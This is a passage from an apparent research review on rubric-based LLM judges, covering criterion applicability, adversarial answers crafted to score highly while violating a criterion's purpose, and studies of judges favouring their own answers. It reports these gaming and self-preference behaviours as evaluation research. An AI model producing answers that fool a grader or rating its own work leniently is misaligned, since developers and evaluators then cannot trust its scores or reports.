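Xie and colleagues measured the coverage of the five broad headings from HelpSteer3, but not their applicability. Roy and colleagues ran Auto-Rubric on UltraFeedback without the final step that condenses criteria into headings, and audited 20 separate criteria. One criterion concerns encryption with the keyword "KEYWORD", another the four principles of teamwork, and a third whether a ten-pound turkey fits in the oven. Few other prompts involve any of these. On average, only 0.6 of the 20 criteria applied to a prompt.

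The choice of rubric probably explains most of the gap. Headings such as clarity would apply to nearly every prompt under either definition. The 3% figure is also specific to UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, Auto-Rubric mostly produced criteria about refusing harmful requests, which would apply to many more of that dataset's prompts.

Judges using criteria about ciphers and turkeys were among the most accurate, possibly because a judge that finds nothing relevant in the rubric can rely on its own opinion, which was already right 68.7% of the time. This opinion also seems to influence the scores for individual criteria. On UltraFeedback, the regression predicted 70.5% of the labels from Auto-Rubric's scores, which would hardly be possible if the judge had given informative scores only where a criterion applied.

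### Breadth and content

The criteria that apply most widely tend to help a judge least. AgentEval's headings applied to 88% of prompts in another dataset and 82% in UltraFeedback, so they contain little specific to UltraFeedback. The turkey criterion, by contrast, would settle one comparison but is useless for nearly all others.

PReMISE's criteria fall in between. One is that the answer should state its main point in the first sentence, which a judge can check on many prompts. The criteria kept after selection matched the labels better but were somewhat less broad.

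However, specificity is a doubtful measure of content. It is a difference in percentage points, so a rubric that applies to 3% of prompts can never score above +3. Using a ratio instead changes the order, since Auto-Rubric's criteria applied 2.3 times as often to UltraFeedback as to the other dataset, and PReMISE's only 1.15 times as often. High specificity isn't always desirable either. The selected PReMISE rubric from Arena-Expert-5K applied to 58% of that dataset's prompts and 28% of UltraFeedback's, which makes it a better description of expert questions but a worse general rubric.

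Precise criteria can also be easier to exploit. For each criterion, Roy and colleagues had a model write 500 answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. An attack succeeded if the judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model, which didn't see the score, confirmed that the answer violated that purpose. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time against PReMISE's unselected criteria, 33% against AgentEval's and 30% against Auto-Rubric's. A criterion that requires evidence gives an attacker something definite to fake, such as citations. Auto-Rubric's rate may be low partly because its criteria rarely apply.

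These rates are approximate. Three people checked a sample and agreed that the answer was cheating in only 16 of the 22 cases the model had flagged.

High agreement between judges did not protect the criteria against attacks. On HH-RLHF, judges using the criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI agreed closely (α of 0.81), but 69% of the attacks on those criteria succeeded.

Adding a condition is one way to keep a precise criterion in a general rubric. In one of the paper's examples, a criterion about complete, working code gains an opening instruction to give a score of 0 if the user didn't ask for code, along with a warning not to reward placeholder comments. Edits of this kind cut the success rate of attacks on PReMISE's unselected criteria from 46% to 36%. Agreement hardly changed, and judges' preference accuracy stayed at about 65%.

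### Do judges favour their own answers under a rubric?

Even a well-written criterion needs a judge to apply it, and two studies from 2026 disagree about whether judges apply criteria fairly when grading their own work.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers. They counted how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it:

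self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own failures / error rate on failures by unrelated models

A ratio above 1 means the judge is more lenient towards itself. This design separates self-preference from general leniency. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
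| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Programs can check the criteria in IFEval and in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, so the right verdicts are known. GPT-5's ratio of 20 compares two low error rates, since the model was right on 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

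Results were mixed on HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective. Six of the 12 judges clearly favoured themselves and four were clearly harder on themselves. GPT-5 scored itself more than four points out of 100 too high relative to how it scored other models, which could change its place in a ranking. But HealthBench has no verdicts known to be correct, so the team used the majority opinion of five large models as the reference. GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with that majority about its own answers.

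The bias was stronger for criteria that penalise a fault, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. It was weaker for criteria about following instructions. A vote by judges from five model families reduced the bias on IFEval but didn't remove it.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no such bias. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886. Sonnet gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Both judges scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, and the gap was larger when Luna was grading.

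The tasks differed in how much they left to the judge. Sixteen of the 24 exam questions came with an official answer, so grading those mostly meant comparing answers. On 12 of the questions, the study removed the detailed criteria but kept any official answer, and the judges agreed as well as before. When it removed the official answers too, their agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and scores rose. HealthBench's judges have no official answers. A judge of LiveCodeBench has objective criteria but apparently must work out whether the code passes each test. A model that made a mistake while writing the code may make the same mistake while checking it, which would produce a high ratio without any favouritism.

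The exam study's measure was also much less sensitive. Suppose a model's answers fail 10% of the criteria, and a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failures but 4% of other models'. The self-preference ratio is 1.5, but this bias adds only 0.2 points out of 100 to the judge's average score for itself. The exam study compared averages over 24 questions and treated larger differences than this as noise. With only one model per company, it also could not separate self-preference from other differences between the two models, a limitation stated in the study.

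The two results are compatible because an official answer may limit a judge's self-preference more than criteria that require interpretation do. General criteria extracted from preferences are more like HealthBench's criteria than an exam's answer key, so a developer who uses them to compare models should avoid relying on a judge from the same family as one of those models.

### Redundant, compound and missing criteria

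Some faults in a rubric are visible in its text before any judge uses it. Aich and colleagues describe nine kinds of fault and propose measurements for detecting them.

Redundant criteria are the easiest to find. A program compares the embeddings of every pair of criteria and flags pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8. When the team planted faults in expert-written rubrics, this signal responded only to duplicates.

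Compound criteria combine several requirements, so it is unclear how to score an answer that meets only some of them. In the PReMISE audit, one of AutoRule's criteria covers both the syntax of a database query and the use of line segments to connect points. AutoRule had the lowest score for well-formed criteria, passing an average of 2.1 out of five checks, compared with 4.2 for the unselected PReMISE rubrics.

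A common measure of quality can reward this fault. Aich and colleagues have five simulated experts list the task's objectives and rate how relevant each criterion is to each objective. The rubric's average relevance is:

relevance = (1/M) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Wⱼ Rᵢⱼ

Here M is the number of criteria, Wⱼ is the weight of objective j, and Rᵢⱼ is the relevance of criterion i to that objective, from 0 to 1. Suppose a rubric for the packed lunch has two equally important objectives, that the food is safe for the child and that it keeps without a fridge. With one criterion for each objective, both criteria score 0.5 and so does the rubric. Merging them into "contains no nuts and keeps without a fridge" raises the score to 1.0, though the rubric has no new requirements and is harder to apply. Aich and colleagues saw the same rise in their experiments and recommend reporting the number of criteria alongside average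 relevance. PReMISE's applicability may have a similar weakness, since a compound criterion can seem relevant whenever any part of it is.

The method looks for missing criteria by comparing each objective's importance with its share of the rubric's total weight. A lunch rubric that rewarded only variety, for example, would give no weight to safety. The comparison would reveal this mismatch only if the simulated experts had included safety among the objectives.

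Aich and colleagues tested 17 such signals on 60 expert-written rubrics, planting one of eight faults at a time. A simple classifier identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 when asked to name the fault directly. The comparison favours the classifier because it used the changes between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude saw only one version and also had to recognise undamaged rubrics. A developer with a newly extracted rubric would also have no clean original, and would need typical values from many other rubrics to know whether a signal is unusually high or low.

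The test for missing criteria also needs a task description to derive the objectives from, so it suits a rubric for one prompt. For a general rubric, a developer would have to repeat the test on a sample of prompts and look for objectives that the rubric regularly leaves out.
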